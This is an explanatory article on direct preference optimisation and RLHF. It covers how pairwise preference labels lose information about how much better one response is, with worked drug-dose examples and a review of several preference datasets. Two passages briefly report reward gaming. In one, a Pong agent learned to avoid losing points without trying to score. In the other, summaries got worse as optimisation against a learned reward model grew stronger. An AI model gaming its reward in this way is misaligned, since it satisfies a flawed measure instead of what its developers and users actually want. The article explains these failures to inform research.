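# Direct preference optimisation and how offline alignment methods treat preference strength

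## Training a language model on pairwise comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way of fitting language models to human preferences. Both methods learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labelled to show which response a judge preferred. The label doesn't record how much better that response was, so a pair in which one answer could have killed the reader gets the same form of label as a pair in which one answer is slightly clumsy. Researchers call this missing quantity preference strength, and methods that train on a fixed set of such pairs differ in how they handle its absence.

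DPO remains a stage in open training pipelines. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 Think models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks, some of which can be checked automatically. They report gains at each stage.

### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, which researchers write as π(y | x) and call a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule a system uses to pick its actions. Here the action is usually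 the whole response. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, training can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

A model trained on large amounts of internet text writes fluently, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

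Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. This weakness bears directly on preference strength, because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated text and not on how much an error matters to a reader.

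Comparisons supply some of what demonstrations lack. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. "Chosen" is a relative term. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both responses may be wrong, and the chosen one may simply be less wrong. Training on these pairs usually uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. One copy, the policy, is trained further. The other stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref, and is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

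### The Bradley-Terry model and two example pairs

People disagree about which response is better. When Stiennon and colleagues had researchers compare summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take four points. A model of preferences therefore has to predict the probability of a choice, and most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons.

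The formula assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a number that is higher for better responses. Nobody observes this number directly. The difference between two rewards passes through the sigmoid function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, approaches 1 as z grows and approaches 0 as z falls. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

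P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = e^(r(x, y₁)) / (e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this model of choice with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. As with Elo ratings, only differences in reward affect the predictions, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that they can determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, provided that the model of choice is right.

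Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take. In pair A, the chosen answer gives a safe dose and the rejected answer gives a dangerous one. In pair B, both answers give the safe dose, but the rejected one is worded less well. Suppose also that the reward gap, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, is 4 in pair A and 0.4 in pair B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the chosen answer is preferred is about 0.98 in pair A and 0.60 in pair B.

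| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the rejected answer | dangerous drug dose | weaker wording |
| Reward gap | 4 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a judge picks the better answer | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| Odds in favour of the better answer | about 55 to 1 | about 1.5 to 1 |
| Chance that two independent judges agree | 96% | 52% |
| Label after one judgement for the better answer | chosen over rejected | chosen over rejected |

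If a thousand judges looked at each pair, about 982 would pick the better answer in pair A and about 599 in pair B, so the difference would be visible in the counts. Most training sets have far fewer judgements per pair, often just one. With one judgement each, the two pairs usually get identical labels. The label also has a 40% chance of marking the worse answer as preferred in pair B, compared with under 2% in pair A.

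The formula assumes that judges almost never err when the gap is large enough, but real judges sometimes misread or press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. With that correction, the probability for pair A falls to 0.934, while the probability for pair B barely changes, to 0.589. The probability also cannot exceed 0.95, however large the gap.

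### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs this number, r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. They then choose φ to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

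−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

If the reward model starts by scoring both responses equally, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss on the pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. At the start, pairs A and B have the same loss and the same gradient with respect to the score difference. The reward model can learn different score gaps for them only from patterns across many comparisons, for instance if judges nearly always reject dangerous doses but disagree about wording.

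The second stage trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty holds it near the reference model. The policy maximises

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[·] is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

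KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over many responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy nearer the reference model.

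The two example pairs show how reward gaps affect this objective. Suppose that the reward model has learned the true gaps and that the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.5, ignoring all other responses. Raising the better answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 creates a KL divergence of about 0.37. It also raises the average reward by 0.4 times the gap, which is 1.6 in pair A and 0.16 in pair B. With β = 1, this change raises the objective in pair A but lowers it in pair B. With β = 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.04 and the change raises the objective in both pairs. The best policy therefore depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction, and a reward model that ranks two responses correctly but gets the gap wrong will move the policy too far or not far enough.

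Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard approach is a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, and 40 contractors labelled the data. The labellers preferred the output of a resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

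The KL penalty keeps training stable, and Stiennon and colleagues give two further reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because the reward model is only an estimate from a limited sample of comparisons. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the same project, reports that when the company trained summarisation policies under penalties of different sizes, people's ratings of the summaries eventually fell as optimisation grew stronger.

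### Why judges compare responses instead of scoring them

The main objection to asking people for scores, which could record the size of the gap between two responses, is that the scores are unreliable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that different people, or one person in different moods, may rate the same response differently. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two responses is better. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human choices between short clips, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

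They also tested whether the form of the data matters without human error, using the tasks' true rewards to generate both comparisons and scores. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the scale of reward varied so widely that scores were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither form was consistently better. They note that this reduction would not suit the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter to learning.

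Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that comparisons are less biased and more consistent than ratings, and generally easier to give. They add that each comparison carries little information, which leaves a reward model prone to crediting the wrong feature of a response. The evidence on ease is mixed. In a user study in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding. That study measured speed and perceived effort, not consistency, so the better argument for comparisons is that people's answers agree more.

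Some information about preferences is lost after annotators have answered. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) observes that even when annotators rank several responses, developers often reduce the ranking to chosen and rejected pairs because these are easy to train on.

### Offline and online training

An offline method trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples no new responses from the policy. An online method generates responses from the current policy throughout training and learns from judgements of them. The second stage of RLHF is online in this sense, even if all the human comparisons were collected beforehand, because the reward model scores newly sampled responses. Standard DPO is offline. It trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

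Offline methods are attractive because they are cheaper than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. Offline methods need no sampling during training, and developers can reuse published preference datasets.

The drawback is that the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues saw an early version of this problem when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, in a test where a program replaced the human judges and labelled pairs using the tasks' true rewards. The reward model captured only part of the true goal, and on the game Pong the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. That experiment tested a reward model rather than DPO, but DPO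 can have the same problem because responses that become common late in training may look unlike anything the judges compared. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online learning often did better than offline learning, but argues that offline methods still merit study. Online variants of preference optimisation fall between the two, keeping the pairwise labels but drawing new pairs from the current policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says they expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons tend to hide.

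The offline setting removes a chance to correct for labels that don't record preference strength. If a reward model has learned from many comparisons how bad a dangerous dose is, it can apply that estimate to every new answer the policy produces. An offline method without a reward model has only the original pairs, and pairs A and B have identical labels.

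## How direct preference optimisation works and what its loss cannot see

Under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, every reward function has exactly one best policy, and that policy determines the reward function apart from a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to rewrite the reward model's loss so that it trains the policy directly. The size of the reward gap between two responses matters throughout the derivation, and is lost only when the loss is applied to a dataset with one label per pair.

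### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose that somebody knows the reward r(x, y) of every response, and that the policy may be any probability distribution at all. For a single prompt, maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising

E[log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β],

which is the original objective divided by −β. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

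Z(x), known as the partition function, is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the expression to be minimised in terms of π* gives

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).

The policy does not affect log Z(x), so it can lower the total only by reducing the KL divergence. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

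For any two responses to one prompt, the best policy multiplies their probability ratio under the reference model by e^(gap/β). In the drug-dose example, the gap is 4 in pair A and 0.4 in pair B. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.982 in pair A and 0.599 in pair B, the same as the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. At β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.982 in pair B and nearly 1 in pair A.

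Developers can't apply this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

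r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log (π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log (π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

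Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. For a policy π_θ in the middle of training, the quantity β log (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of response y. The implicit margin of a pair, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. An equivalent form is

m = β [log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x)) − log (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))].

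*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation that a positive margin means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's is higher than under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express the same preferences as any other reward function, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Any reward function can be put in this form by adding a suitable number for each prompt to the rewards of all its responses, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

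The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and can't adjust every response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a small example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with too little freedom to rank them all correctly. DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 0.21, and the average reward fell below that of the starting policy. The failure also depended on how often each pair appeared in the data. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward.

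### The loss

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training and chooses its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))],

where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. For one pair it is simply −log σ(m). This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as binary logistic prediction, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is 1 or −1 according to which response the judge preferred.

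To compute the loss on a pair, the training program runs both responses through the policy and the frozen reference model. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response under each model and combines the four totals into the margin. It then adjusts only the policy. When no reference model that matches the data is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses.

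The finished loss contains no separate KL penalty. All that remains of the penalty is β, which sets how much the probability ratio must change to produce a margin of a given size. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a margin of 2 means that the chosen-to-rejected ratio has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At β = 0.1, their default, the same margin requires a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the probability of each token need only rise by about 5% in the chosen response and fall by a similar amount in the rejected one.

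### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. For a single pair it is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It is the probability that the model, read as a Bradley-Terry judge, currently assigns to the wrong choice. (The derivation in the paper's appendix prints the two responses the wrong way round, which would make the weight grow with the margin. The formula in the main text has the right order.)

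| Implicit margin | Loss | Weight | Chosen-to-rejected ratio compared with the start, at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 55 times smaller |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 | 2.2 times larger |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 55 times larger |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | about 3,000 times larger |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. As a pair's margin grows, its weight falls, to 0.119 at a margin of 2. The weight never reaches zero, so a pair that is always labelled the same way keeps pushing the margin up.

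Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight. On summarisation, the simpler method produced strings of repeated words, such as "when when when". The log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, and the unweighted method keeps lowering it with undiminished strength after the model has learned the comparison.

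Since the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, it doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists the ways this margin can grow: the chosen response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, the growth typically comes from suppressing the rejected response.

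The margin also measures only change from the reference model, so it doesn't show which answer the policy now favours. If the reference model is 100 times more likely to give the dangerous dose in pair A than the safe one, the initial margin is still 0 and the initial weight still 0.5. If training at β = 0.5 then brings the margin to 2, the loss falls to 0.127 and the library logs the pair as correctly ordered, but the policy is still almost twice as likely to give the dangerous dose as the safe one.

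### What the loss leaves out

The weight DPO gives each pair depends on the model's current margin between the chosen and rejected answers, not on how much better the chosen answer was. Rafailov and colleagues call this factor an importance weight. Pairs A and B start with the same loss and weight. If both reach a margin of 2, both have a weight of 0.119, although that margin is half the true gap in pair A and five times the true gap in pair B.

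A wrong label can receive more weight than a right one. Suppose the model has learned to prefer clearer wording, with a margin of 2 on pairs like B. A similar pair with the label reversed then has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.881, more than seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such reversals are common in pair B and rare in pair A. A high weight may therefore result from a doubtful label as easily as from a serious error.

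Two pairs with equal weights can still change the network differently, because the bracket in the gradient depends on the text. In the simplified model of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, where log-probability ratios are linear in a set of features, the update is the weight multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features. A pair of very different texts can therefore move the model more than a pair of similar ones. But the amount of text that differs is a poor guide to the severity of an error, since changing "mg" to "g" alters a single word and could kill a patient, while a harmless rewrite may alter every sentence.

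DPO software also leaves out the strength of a preference. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes log-probabilities from the two models, the positions of the chosen and rejected responses, and β, but has no argument for a score. Hugging Face's trainer takes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. NVIDIA's guide to another training library, *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, gives each preferred response rank 0 and each rejected response rank 1. Two of its rejected answers are the false claim that Munich is the capital of Germany and "I don't know" in reply to a sum, and both get rank 1.

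Many datasets start from scores, but the scores affect DPO training only through the pairs they produce. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show this in Proposition 7 of *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, holding fixed the candidate responses, the policy, the reference model, β and the procedure that turns a ranking into pairs. The DPO loss is an average over pairs, and each term contains four log-probabilities and β but no score. Two scoring rules that produce the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses, counting repeats, therefore give the same loss and gradient at every setting of the parameters.

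Cieślak and Łubiński apply the result to rules that add two scores together, with a weight w on one of them. Suppose answer 1 scores 2 for safety and 1 for style, while answer 2 scores 0 for safety and 2 for style. With weight w on safety, their totals are 2w + 1 and 2, so answer 1 wins whenever w is above 0.5. It wins by 0.02 at w = 0.51 and by 1,999 at w = 1,000, but the training pair is the same, so DPO learns the same thing from it. Raising w to make the model more careful about safety would change nothing unless some pair switched order or the procedure selected different pairs.

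That exception matters in practice. Cieślak and Łubiński trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to design engine parts that had to be feasible to make and close to a target mass. They varied the rule for ranking candidate designs and kept the candidates, number of pairs and training settings the same. When the rule added the feasibility and mass scores, 13.4% of the trained model's designs met both requirements. When it put infeasible designs last and ranked the rest by mass, 31.1% did. The two rules had only about a tenth of their pairs in common. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both kinds of rule produced nearly identical pairs, and the trained models succeeded on 64.7% and 64.2% of attempts. Scores can therefore influence DPO through the choice of which responses to pair, but not through the size of the gap between their scores.

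Other researchers have made the same criticism more informally. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the DPO objective can't reflect how strongly a judge prefers one response. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) give the example of a pair in which one response is toxic and an annotator will strongly prefer the other. *MixDPO* (2026) attributes the problem to β, which it interprets as the sensitivity of choices to differences in reward. It argues that using one value of β for every example treats all annotations as equally decisive.

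These criticisms apply when each pair has a single label. If many judges label the same pair, the loss can also use the split in their votes.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2-large, a small early model. They took 25,000 review openings, sampled four continuations of each and scored them with a sentiment classifier. The four continuations gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all. The classifier's scores measured how much more positive one continuation was than another, but the pairs recorded only which one was more positive. A continuation rated 95% likely to be positive would get the same label whether it was paired with one rated 94% or one rated 2%.

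Discarding those sizes did no visible harm. In 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest average classifier score at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even outperformed PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. This supports learning from order alone, but the setting favoured it because the labels contained no human error, the data covered a single quality, and every opening came with a full ranking of its four continuations. The comparison also didn't separate the effect of the data from that of the training algorithm, since PPO could have used its scores poorly.

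GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, although two raters agreed with each other on only 65% of those judgements. When Rafailov and colleagues gave the same models news articles, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

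The third task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced responses that beat the chosen responses in the test set. It roughly matched a procedure that needs much more compute because it samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO was weak because the researchers used a publicly available PPO model that did no better than the base model it was trained from.

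On summarisation and dialogue, the two tasks with human preferences, the main measure was the win rate. Like the training labels, a win rate records which response is better but not by how much. A model that won 60% of comparisons narrowly and lost the rest through dangerous errors would score the same as one that won 60% and lost the rest only on style. The experiments therefore showed that DPO could compete with PPO at producing preferred responses, but gave little evidence about how either method handles rare, serious mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a slight decline late in dialogue training was due to over-optimisation.

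### The case for the design

DPO is attractive mainly because it replaces both stages of RLHF with one supervised loss, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, both note. The reference model never changes, so a program can also compute that model's log-probabilities just once, before training.

DPO also avoids a source of instability in reinforcement learning. PPO's updates can vary widely from one batch of sampled responses to the next unless it subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect for a given prompt, and that baseline can be difficult to learn. In DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the term that the baseline would estimate.

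The reduction in compute holds at a much larger scale than in the 2023 experiments. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta adapted the published method. It trained mainly on recent comparisons between responses from its best models of earlier rounds, which kept the data close to what the current policy would write. It also excluded formatting tokens from the loss and made a further change to stop the probability of chosen responses from falling. The result is therefore stronger evidence for DPO as part of a repeated cycle of data collection and training than for a single pass over an old dataset.

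According to *WildTrace* (2026), it is now typical to combine DPO with reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3 does. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report, describes a small language model trained by distillation (learning from a stronger model's outputs), then a short DPO run, then two runs of reinforcement learning.

Scores are unreliable, which is also a reason to ignore their sizes, since a method that used them would carry any errors into the policy. But DPO discards accurate sizes too, even a reliable record that the rejected answer in pair A was dangerous and the one in pair B was only clumsy.

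## What preference strength means and how it is recorded

Papers on preference optimisation use "strength" for at least five quantities: the difference in value between two responses, the choice probability, a rater's confidence, a rating gap, and the policy's own implicit margin. A developer who wants to add the missing information about strength back into training must first decide which of these to record. They often rise together, as when one response recommends a drug dose that every judge can recognise as dangerous. When one is high and another is low, a method that relies on the wrong one may concentrate on pairs that matter little.

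### Five quantities under one name

In the strict sense, preference strength is how much better one response is than another for the person whose preferences the model should follow. The RLHF objective weighs this difference against the KL penalty. The difference also determines which of two faults to fix when a model can't fix both.

The choice probability is the share of repeated judgements, or of raters, that would favour a given response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it directly measures the difference in value between two responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, dispute this with two cases, one where the rejected response differs from the chosen one only by an obvious spelling error and one where it gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every judge would reject both, but near-unanimity may show only that a difference is easy to see. The formula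 gives both pairs about the same reward gap, although the medical error could do far more harm.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the formula that makes the problem exact. It divides the reward gap by a noise scale q, which measures how much judgements vary on a given prompt:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x)).

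Suppose the dangerous dose has a gap of 4 and a noise scale of 1, while the spelling slip has a gap of 0.4 and a noise scale of 0.1. Both pairs then have a choice probability of σ(4), or 0.982. If the dose is hard for a layperson to check and its noise scale rises to 10, its probability falls to 0.599, the same as for the clumsy wording in pair B. Multiplying the rewards and the noise scale by the same number changes no probability, so even with unlimited votes we can estimate only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale.

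A rater's confidence is how sure they are about which response is better. A rater can be certain about a trivial difference, such as the spelling slip, or unsure about a serious one. For example, a rater with no medical training who sees two different doses may know that one could kill but not which. If that rater marks one answer as "slightly better", the label records their doubt rather than a small difference between the answers.

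Preference strength is also hard to define when raters disagree. Suppose half of them think an answer about assisted dying should set out the patient's options, half think it should decline to, and each side considers the other response seriously wrong. The choice probability is 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of zero, as it would for two nearly identical answers. Averaging the raters' own statements of strength also gives zero. The pair has no single difference in value until somebody decides whose preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by aiming to satisfy the model developer's preferences.

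| Case | Difference in value | Choice probability | Raters' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose that raters recognise | large | near 1 | high |
| Obvious spelling slip | small | near 1 | high |
| Dangerous dose that raters can't identify | large | near 0.5 | low |
| Slightly clumsy wording | small | about 0.6 | low |
| Question of principle that divides raters | large, in opposite directions | near 0.5 | high |

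A rating gap is the difference between the scores that a person, an AI judge or a reward model gives the two responses. It is an estimate of the difference in value and includes the scorer's errors. If the scorer is a reward model trained on binary comparisons, its gap is an estimate of the log-odds of the choice, so the spelling slip can again produce as large a gap as the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum criticise earlier attempts to account for strength, including that of Amini and colleagues, for this reason, because the strengths came from reward models trained on ordinal feedback.

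The implicit margin describes the policy, not the raters. A large margin is not evidence that a pair was important, because it may mean that the policy has learned the pair thoroughly, or only that the responses are long.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback also gives differences whose sizes can be compared. On a cardinal scale, a gap of 2 must represent twice as much value as a gap of 1, wherever the two gaps fall. The zero point can be arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, preserves these comparisons. Squaring positive scores preserves their order but not the relative sizes of the gaps.

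For training, the unit also has to mean the same thing on different prompts. If the gaps of 4 and 0.4 in the drug-dose example are cardinal, correcting one dangerous dose is worth ten improvements in wording. Training a policy with limited capacity requires such comparisons, because a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen. If several people supply the scores, the unit also has to mean the same thing for each person.

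Points on an ordinary rating scale need not meet these conditions. Suppose raters give 1 to a dangerous answer, 2 to a wrong but harmless one, 3 to a partly correct one, 4 to a correct but clumsy one, and 5 to a correct and clear one. The difference between 5 and 4 is a little extra effort for the reader, while the difference between 2 and 1 could be someone's death, yet both count as one point. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for the better response, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one.

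Grading scales also have a top grade. "Much better" covers every difference above some level, so an answer that avoids a fatal error may get the same grade as one that simply addresses the question when the other answer doesn't. But grades can still separate cases that votes cannot. If raters always prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one, and a safe dose to a dangerous one, both preferred answers win every vote, but a rater can grade the first "slightly better" and the second "much better".

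Ordinal regression is a standard statistical method for using grades without assuming that they are evenly spaced. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models. The model places boundaries along the range of possible reward gaps and learns their positions from the labels. A pair's chance of receiving a grade depends on where its gap lies relative to the boundaries. If the boundary between "better" and "much better" were at 2.5, a pair with a gap of 4 would be labelled "much better" with probability σ(4 − 2.5), or 82%, and a pair with a gap of 0.4 with probability 11%. The method assumes that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt, and it still can't distinguish a gap of 40 from a gap of 400.

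### What three datasets keep and discard

For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last grade covers both a small difference in value and a lack of confidence, so an annotator who couldn't tell which of two recommended drug doses was dangerous would use the same grade as one who saw two equally good answers. Meta converted the comparisons into chosen and rejected responses, and used the grade only to set a margin in the reward model's loss.

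For comparisons about safety, Meta added a label that comes closer to recording severity. In 18% of this data the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Pair A, with its dangerous dose, would fall in the first group, and pair B in the second. The label shows a kind of fault without a numerical rating, but it doesn't distinguish a mildly unsafe answer from a lethal one.

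*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller dataset from NVIDIA with a signed scale. Labels run from −3, meaning response 1 is much better, to 3, meaning response 2 is much better, with −1 and 1 meaning slightly better. Annotators could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the pair if the three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. They also left out the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero.

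This procedure handles disagreement between raters oddly. Suppose four raters give the assisted-dying pair scores of 3, 3, −3 and −3. Any three of these scores span six points, so the pair is dropped. If a fifth rater adds another 3, the three most similar scores are all 3, and the pair is kept with the strongest possible label. A three-to-two split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous judgement. Pairs scored 1, −1 and −1 are also dropped, so the final dataset doesn't show whether raters of a missing pair saw little difference between the responses or strongly disagreed.

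In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers hoped to keep its scoring consistent by showing it all four responses to a prompt at once and giving it written descriptions of what each score meant.

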